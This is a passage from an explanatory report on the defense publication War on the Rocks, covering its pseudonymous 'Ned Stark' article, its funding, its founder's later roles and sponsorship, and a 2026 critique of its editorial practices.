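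Sponsorship by generals then protected the officers chosen early, because removing one would call a sponsor's judgment into question. Stark described a commander whose unit had the worst survey results on morale and leadership in the history of his part of the Air Force. His superiors moved him to a staff job for a couple of years and then gave him a larger command. Officers on the fast track learned to avoid risk, and capable colonels outside it gave up and left. Stark wanted to end early selection, have promotion boards consider only an officer's record at the current rank, and add peers' and subordinates' views to commanders' permanent files.

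Evans told Harshaw in 2019 that he was "very skeptical" about using the pseudonym "Ned Stark", the name of a nobleman in *Game of Thrones* who is beheaded after speaking the truth to those in power. By his count, the site had allowed pseudonyms only three times, and it expected writers to meet certain standards. A pseudonym fits awkwardly with the experience rule, because readers can't check the author's experience and have to trust that the editor has.

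Evans knew who Stark was, and he did some research and asked friends in the military for their opinion before concluding that the officer met the standard. In an editor's note, the site told readers that Stark's career would be at serious risk, even after he left the Air Force, and that it had found no violation of law or regulation. These checks were reasonable, but they mostly concerned the author. Stark gave no names or dates for his worst cases and no figures for the "record numbers" of colonels he said were leaving, so readers could not check either claim.

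The best outside support came from General David Goldfein, the Air Force chief of staff, who had already made the article mandatory reading at a meeting of generals. In *The Air Force Chief Responds* (August 2018), he agreed with "aspects" of Stark's writing, promised that Stark would not be punished, and invited him to help review the promotion system. He compared Stark to Ron Keys, who wrote an angry letter to an earlier chief as a captain in 1979 and later became a four-star general. Goldfein did not say which aspects he agreed with, but he was in a position to know if the account was badly wrong, and he did not dispute any of it.

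A week later Goldfein explained his decision to respond on the site's podcast, *A Chat with the Chief* (2018), where many of Evans's questions came from paying members. In May 2019 the author revealed himself in another episode, *The Unmasking of Ned Stark and the Future of Air Force Leadership*, as Colonel Jason Lamb, an intelligence officer who had been commanding a group in Colorado when he wrote the article. Air Force Times' *Ned Stark unveiled* (2019) reported that Lamb had turned down the job to spare his family another move, but had advised the headquarters personnel staff on changes to officer development. He had also become less sure of his proposals after talking to specialists.

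The article's effect is hard to measure. Goldfein's reply shows that the Air Force was already overhauling its evaluation and promotion systems, and Lamb expected major changes to take three to five years once they began. But the article got generals to discuss in public what colonels had been saying in private. It also counts against the claim that a site for insiders will protect their institutions, although the criticism was safe only under a pseudonym.

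The essay by datarepublican criticizes War on the Rocks by contrasting Lamb's case with that of "Cynical Publius," a retired Army officer who had criticized the military's war colleges under that pseudonym in another publication. The essay says the site printed the officer's real name in March 2026 and gave no reason for doing so. The site had made a promise to Lamb but not to the officer. Still, its own 2018 note had recognized that critics can suffer for their views after leaving the service. The essay does not say who decided to name him.

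### Crowdfunding, an investor and members

Evans launched the site with very little money and kept its articles free, so he had to find other things to sell. The main sums on record up to 2019 are these:

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Kickstarter campaign | $4,450 |
| 2015 | Indiegogo campaign | $61,846 |
| Late 2015 | An investor | $100,000 |
| Autumn 2016 | Indiegogo campaign selling early memberships | $37,835 |
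| From February 2017 | Memberships | $4.99 a month or $50 a year |
| 2019 | MacArthur Foundation grant | $40,000 |

Kickstarter and Indiegogo are crowdfunding websites. The first campaign covered little more than web design and other basic costs. Kunzig reports that the second round raised over $70,000, but that figure includes individual contributions made outside Indiegogo. In one Indiegogo appeal, War on the Rocks used First World War posters and asked readers to help with "the next big push." The investor's $100,000 was more than any of the campaigns raised, and datarepublican notes that War on the Rocks has not disclosed the investor's identity.

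Evans offered memberships to support the site without charging for articles. In *You Can Be Among the First War on the Rocks Members* (2016), he promised a weekly webcast in which members could question experts, and a private online forum called the War Hall. The presale passed its $15,000 goal within a day. By March 2017 the site had about 900 paying members, whose dues at full price would have come to between $45,000 and $54,000 a year. That might pay one modest salary in Washington, and Evans had just hired the first full-time employee besides himself. He was already looking to partnerships for more money, starting with the University of Texas. That year the university joined him in launching the Texas National Security Review, a journal of scholarship and policy essays.

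The MacArthur Foundation's grant supported the site's podcasts. American foundations can give money directly to a private company like the one that owns War on the Rocks if the money serves a charitable purpose and they monitor how the company spends it. The grant is a counterexample to datarepublican's claim that foundations cannot give to such companies directly.

Evans wanted readers who worked on national security or cared a great deal about it, not a mass audience. In *The Story of the War on the Rocks Membership and You* (2017), he defined success as "getting and keeping the right eyeballs" and dismissed everyone else with "Meh." When the letter against Trump brought in many new visitors, he told Nieman Lab that most of them were "garbage traffic."

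This was partly because Evans wanted to change what officials did, and a few hundred readers in the right offices could matter more for that than a million elsewhere. He estimated that about 40 percent of readers were current or former members of the military. It also made business sense. A site funded by advertising needs many readers, but members were paying for access to experts and to one another, which large numbers of casual visitors would have made less valuable.

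This plan could give the publication influence only while its small professional readership had some say in policy, and that weakness appeared within weeks of the membership launch. Evans told Nieman Lab that the new Trump administration had left most senior posts empty, so detailed articles on how to improve a policy had few officials to read them. He began to favor broader pieces.

It also attracts defense contractors as advertisers, since they have little use for a mass audience but will pay to reach the people who write military requirements and budgets. In 2019 the site still carried no advertisements, and Harshaw praised this for avoiding conflicts of interest in a field dominated by contractors. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton later became a sponsor.

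## Evans's role in 2025 and 2026

In July 2017 Evans was "Founder and Editor-in-Chief" of War on the Rocks, according to the Clements Center's *University of Texas teams up with War on the Rocks*. He no longer seems to use the title "Editor-in-Chief". His author page on the site and his speaker biography for a 2026 defense software conference describe him, in the same words, only as the founder of War on the Rocks and of a software company, Bedrock Knowledge.

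As of August 2026, the site's submission guidelines also call him "our founder" and direct writers to an online portal. It is unclear who now has the top editing job on the main site, or whether anyone has taken Evans's old title.

### Owner and host

A Small Wars Journal biography lists Evans as chief executive of Metamorphic Media, the private company behind War on the Rocks. The biography is undated, but it is not recent, because it also lists a post at the Texas National Security Review that he no longer holds. In April 2026, War on the Rocks' *About* page still named Metamorphic Media as the site's owner and operator, but the site's *Privacy Policy*, revised on September 4, 2026, names the operator as War on the Rocks Media, Inc. Evans may have reorganized the business or may run two companies. There is no sign that he has sold the business.

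Hosting podcasts is the most visible part of his work. His author page lists ten episodes between June 26 and August 22, 2025, three of them with the analyst Michael Kofman on the war in Ukraine. Other guests that summer included General Christopher Donahue, on deterring Russia in Europe, and Vice Admiral Peter Garvin, on military education. By June 2026, Apple's listing for the main *War on the Rocks* podcast had 326 episodes and credited Evans as the podcast's creator.

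Many of the guests are officials who come on to explain a policy. In May 2025 Evans interviewed the secretary of the Army and the Army's chief of staff about their plans to transform the service. When the head of Sweden's armed forces came on the show, Evans thanked the Swedish embassy on the social network Bluesky for arranging it. His profile there includes the line "I'm not a journalist so please don't mistake me for one." As that suggests, listeners should expect informed questions but not an investigation.

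### The Texas journal and Bedrock Knowledge

For more than seven years Evans also helped run an academic journal, the Texas National Security Review. The University of Texas System had created a network of national-security research centers in 2015, and the quarterly was one of the network's main projects. The network partnered with War on the Rocks, and Evans suggested thinking of the site as the network's "Washington-based action arm." The network and War on the Rocks launched the journal on October 24, 2017, according to the Clements Center's *Introducing the Texas National Security Review* (2017).

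Evans was still the journal's publisher in August 2024, when the university appointed Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who studies authoritarian institutions and Chinese security policy, as editor-in-chief. In *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens as the Editor-in-Chief*, the university said she would work closely with Evans and the War on the Rocks team in Washington.

The university took over the journal during 2025, though the exact date is uncertain. War on the Rocks still carried the journal's podcast in mid-January, the same month the University of Texas Press began printing and distributing the journal. By November, two university centers were administering the journal with money from the University of Texas System, according to *The Changing Face of War* (Klein and Maguire, 2025). Klein and Maguire, who direct those centers, did not mention War on the Rocks or explain why the partnership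 had ended.

They did explain that, with the new press, the journal's articles now appear in academic databases, and that they expected it to join the citation indexes that matter to junior scholars seeking tenure. A university press is better placed to provide both than a media company in Washington.

Evans is not listed on the Texas National Security Review's July 2026 *Masthead*, but some of his old associates are. John Bew, lead author of the 2013 Taliban report, is on the editorial board. Admiral Stavridis, who wrote the first article on War on the Rocks, is on an advisory board.

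According to Evans's biography, Bedrock Knowledge "scales knowledge in and of the modern workforce," from the largest American companies to the armed services. The wording is vague, but it suggests software for training employees or keeping track of what they know, with the military among its customers or intended customers. If the company does sell to the armed services, Evans has a commercial interest in the goodwill of some of the people he interviews. He discloses his connection to the company on his author page, but podcast listeners may never see that page.

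### Cogs of War

Cogs of War is a vertical, or single-subject section of a publication, about defense technology and the companies that produce it. Evans (2025) opened *Introducing Cogs of War* with a 1940 radio address in which President Franklin Roosevelt said that private industry would have to produce arms faster and that the government would advance money for new factories. Evans thought the United States was at a similar point and had responded "only lethargically." He also thought most writing about defense technology was shallow and self-congratulatory, and promised expert articles, interviews, case studies of success and failure, and coverage of new laws.

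Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, supports the section. Evans wrote that the company's money provided the section's "essential resources" and that its expertise would help the two partners find neglected topics. He did not say how much the company was paying. He added that War on the Rocks kept "ultimate editorial control" and that this independence mattered to Booz Allen too.

That promise covers the final decision on each article, but Evans also describes the sponsor as helping to find subjects. A sponsor can influence a publication this way without changing a sentence. The launch article also said both partners believed that America's defense industry "demands urgent renewal." War on the Rocks says on its About page that it reasons "forward to find answers, not backward from predetermined beliefs," but Cogs of War began with a conclusion from which its sponsor could profit,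 even if many people with no contracts at stake would agree with it.

The *Cogs of War* section of War on the Rocks does not look like an advertisement. In August 2026, its page listed articles on memory chips, state industrial policy, the history of stealth aircraft and the nineteenth-century lathe that changed American gunmaking, along with an interview with Michael Duffey, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons and equipment. The page clearly identifies the sponsor in a line about an "epic partnership." The headlines don't show which articles the editors turned down, or whether they would publish a harsh one about Booz Allen.

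Harshaw's 2019 praise for a site without advertisements is out of date. By September 2026 the site's footer, visible on War on the Rocks' *Cogs of War Newsletter Sign-Up* page, linked to "Advertising" and "Events and Sponsorships," and the privacy policy listed measuring ad placements as one use of readers' data. Sponsorship of a whole section also creates a bigger conflict of interest than an ordinary advertisement would, because the sponsor belongs to the industry the section covers.

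Evans hosted the section's podcast for most of its first year. On May 14, 2026, he handed it over to Jonathan Panter, a former naval officer turned scholar, who also became the section's executive editor. In *Meet the New Host of Cogs of War*, Evans and Panter (2026) discussed Panter's background and plans. By August, Panter was conducting its main interviews, including the one with Duffey.

### AI

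Evans has hosted discussions of AI since at least 2018 but does not appear to have published a signed position on it. In June 2018 he interviewed Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania about an article in the Texas National Security Review on how AI might affect the balance of power between countries. The unsigned episode description, reproduced on CNAS's *Horns of a Dilemma Podcast* (2018) page, refers to the technology as "potentially earth-shaking" but also raises the question of whether predictions of radical change are right.

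On August 14, 2025, Evans hosted Brad Carson and Liza Tobin for an episode on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its business in China. That spring, he had posted on Bluesky, without comment, a sentence from a news story about American limits on chip exports. According to the story, Nvidia had responded by designing chips that came as close to the limits as possible while remaining legal to sell in China. Evans also reposted a message that called a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years "insane."

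These posts may hint at support for tighter export controls and for state regulation, but people share things for many reasons. Evans was much more direct on other subjects. On the same account in early 2025, he wrote that he supported military aid to Ukraine and had criticized both parties for holding it up, and that President Volodymyr Zelensky had badly mishandled a meeting at the White House. He also objected to tariffs on Australian steel and aluminum. Since he gives opinions freely there, general caution does not fully explain why he has not stated a view on AI.

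Evans came closest to a signed position on AI in the launch article for Cogs of War, where he asked the armed forces to adopt "cutting-edge technology across all facets of defense." This presumably includes AI, but the article never mentions it or addresses harder questions, such as how much a commander should rely on a machine's advice.

War on the Rocks planned to take up such questions in a separate section, and in June 2026 it advertised for an editor. The advertisement, *Executive Editor for a Military AI Vertical* (2026), said that decisions now under way would determine how the United States used AI in everything from battlefield command to nuclear deterrence. The section was meant to help make military AI useful to the country and its troops "without sacrificing the ethical principles, accountability, and human responsibility" that decisions about war require. This emphasis differs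 from that of the Cogs of War launch, which was mostly about speed and staying ahead of rivals. But the advertisement was unsigned, so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of Evans's own opinions.

The editor would commission and edit articles, host a podcast, and balance contributions from companies, universities and government. Applicants needed eight years of professional experience and a strong network of contacts in AI. Some listed duties refer to "defense technology and industry," the subject of Cogs of War, so War on the Rocks may have adapted an older advertisement. If so, the duties are weak evidence of how the new section would differ.

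The advertised job also involved working closely with the section's "sponsor(s) and partner(s)," which the advertisement did not name. Booz Allen could be one of the sponsors, but the advertisement does not confirm it. The salary was $120,000 to $190,000. Even the lower figure is more than twice what the site's 900 members in 2017 would together have paid in a year.

Applications closed on June 29, and there was no sign of the AI section four months later. In early September, the War on the Rocks home page had a place for Cogs of War but none for an AI section, although its lead article was about whether AI makes conflicts escalate. As late as October 27, the site put an article on AI and military planning under Cogs of War. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) opens with a 2025 event at Nellis Air Force Base, where an AI system was assigned to draw up courses of action, the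 alternative plans from which a commander chooses. The article would seem to belong in the new section if that section existed.

### The 2026 criticism

In the essay that attacked War on the Rocks as part of the foreign-policy establishment, datarepublican also criticized the partnership with Booz Allen. Datarepublican is Jennica Pounds, a database engineer who made her name public after someone else had exposed it, according to The Blaze's *DataRepublican shatters doxxing threat by going public*. By September 2026 she worked for the Pentagon, according to The Intercept's *Far-Right Hacker Touting Cyber Attacks on Leftist Sites Has Close Ties* (2026). In the essay, she supports changes that the Pentagon's leadership wants and complains that others have not disclosed their government posts. She mentions no post of her own, though she may not have had the job when she wrote the essay.

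She is right that a contractor sponsors the defense-technology section, but Evans announced this himself and it is disclosed on the section's page. She also seems to be right that the site has no published conflict-of-interest policy. The main links in its footer lead to pages about advertising, sponsorship and submissions, with none about ethics. The site does ask writers for their professional background when they pitch, and it can print a note about the author under an article. These practices give readers some information about the writers, but not about what a sponsor may ask for or when an editor with an outside job should step aside. The closest thing to a rule on sponsors is Evans's one-sentence assurance about "ultimate editorial control" in a launch announcement.

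In the essay, Datarepublican goes further and treats the site as a "captured institution," partly because the editor of the Texas National Security Review also had a visiting post at the Army War College. Datarepublican considers the journal inseparable from War on the Rocks, which was reasonable in 2024. But the University of Texas had taken over the journal by the time of the essay, so the editor's other job is weak evidence of how War on the Rocks makes decisions.

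The argument about realism has a similar problem. The essay treats the removal of "realist lens" from the About page, less than a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, as the end of the site's founding identity. The April 2026 version of the page lacked the phrase, but it still quoted the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau on power and named "fear, honor, and interest" as the forces that drive states. The essay itself identifies these two ideas as the basis of the original realist lens. The phrase was also still in the home page's description for search engines in September 2026. That may only be old text that nobody updated, so the About page is the better evidence against the claim.

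The site's name for the Department of Defense is a small editorial choice that also fits poorly with the idea that it serves the Pentagon. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, but in a note under some articles, War on the Rocks says it will keep the old name until Congress changes it by law. Datarepublican could answer that the site is loyal to an older establishment rather than the current leadership, but in that case its editors' ties to today's Pentagon matter less.

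The most serious charge concerns the naming of "Cynical Publius." On February 26, 2026, the retired officer behind that pseudonym published a proposal for the war colleges, where senior officers study strategy, to dismiss most of their civilian professors, end accreditation by civilian boards, and focus more on military force than on diplomacy. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered a review of the colleges the next day. Duplessis (2026), a retired infantry officer and National War College graduate, replied on War on the Rocks on March 13 in *Military Senior Service Colleges Require Reform*. He agreed that the colleges needed a fresh look, but argued that American forces already fought well and struggled to turn battlefield victories into political results, so their senior officers needed more than extra lessons in tactics.

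Datarepublican is right about the central fact, that Duplessis gave the officer's real name. He did so in his second paragraph without explaining why, and his argument did not need it. Mackubin Owens, a former Naval War College professor, agreed with Duplessis's main point but used only the pseudonym when he described the same exchange in the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and the future of professional military education* (2026). Duplessis was an outside contributor, but War on the Rocks is responsible for what it published. The editors later corrected a sentence that had reversed the results of two Prussian battles, but they left the name in.

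The essay presents the naming as an establishment's attempt to protect itself, but this motive is only an inference, and the essay cites no message or witness to support it. It also doesn't show that the name was secret before March. If the name was already easy to find, printing it did less harm, though it was still unnecessary. Duplessis does not say how he knew the name. Evans does not appear to have explained the contrast with "Ned Stark" or answered the essay.
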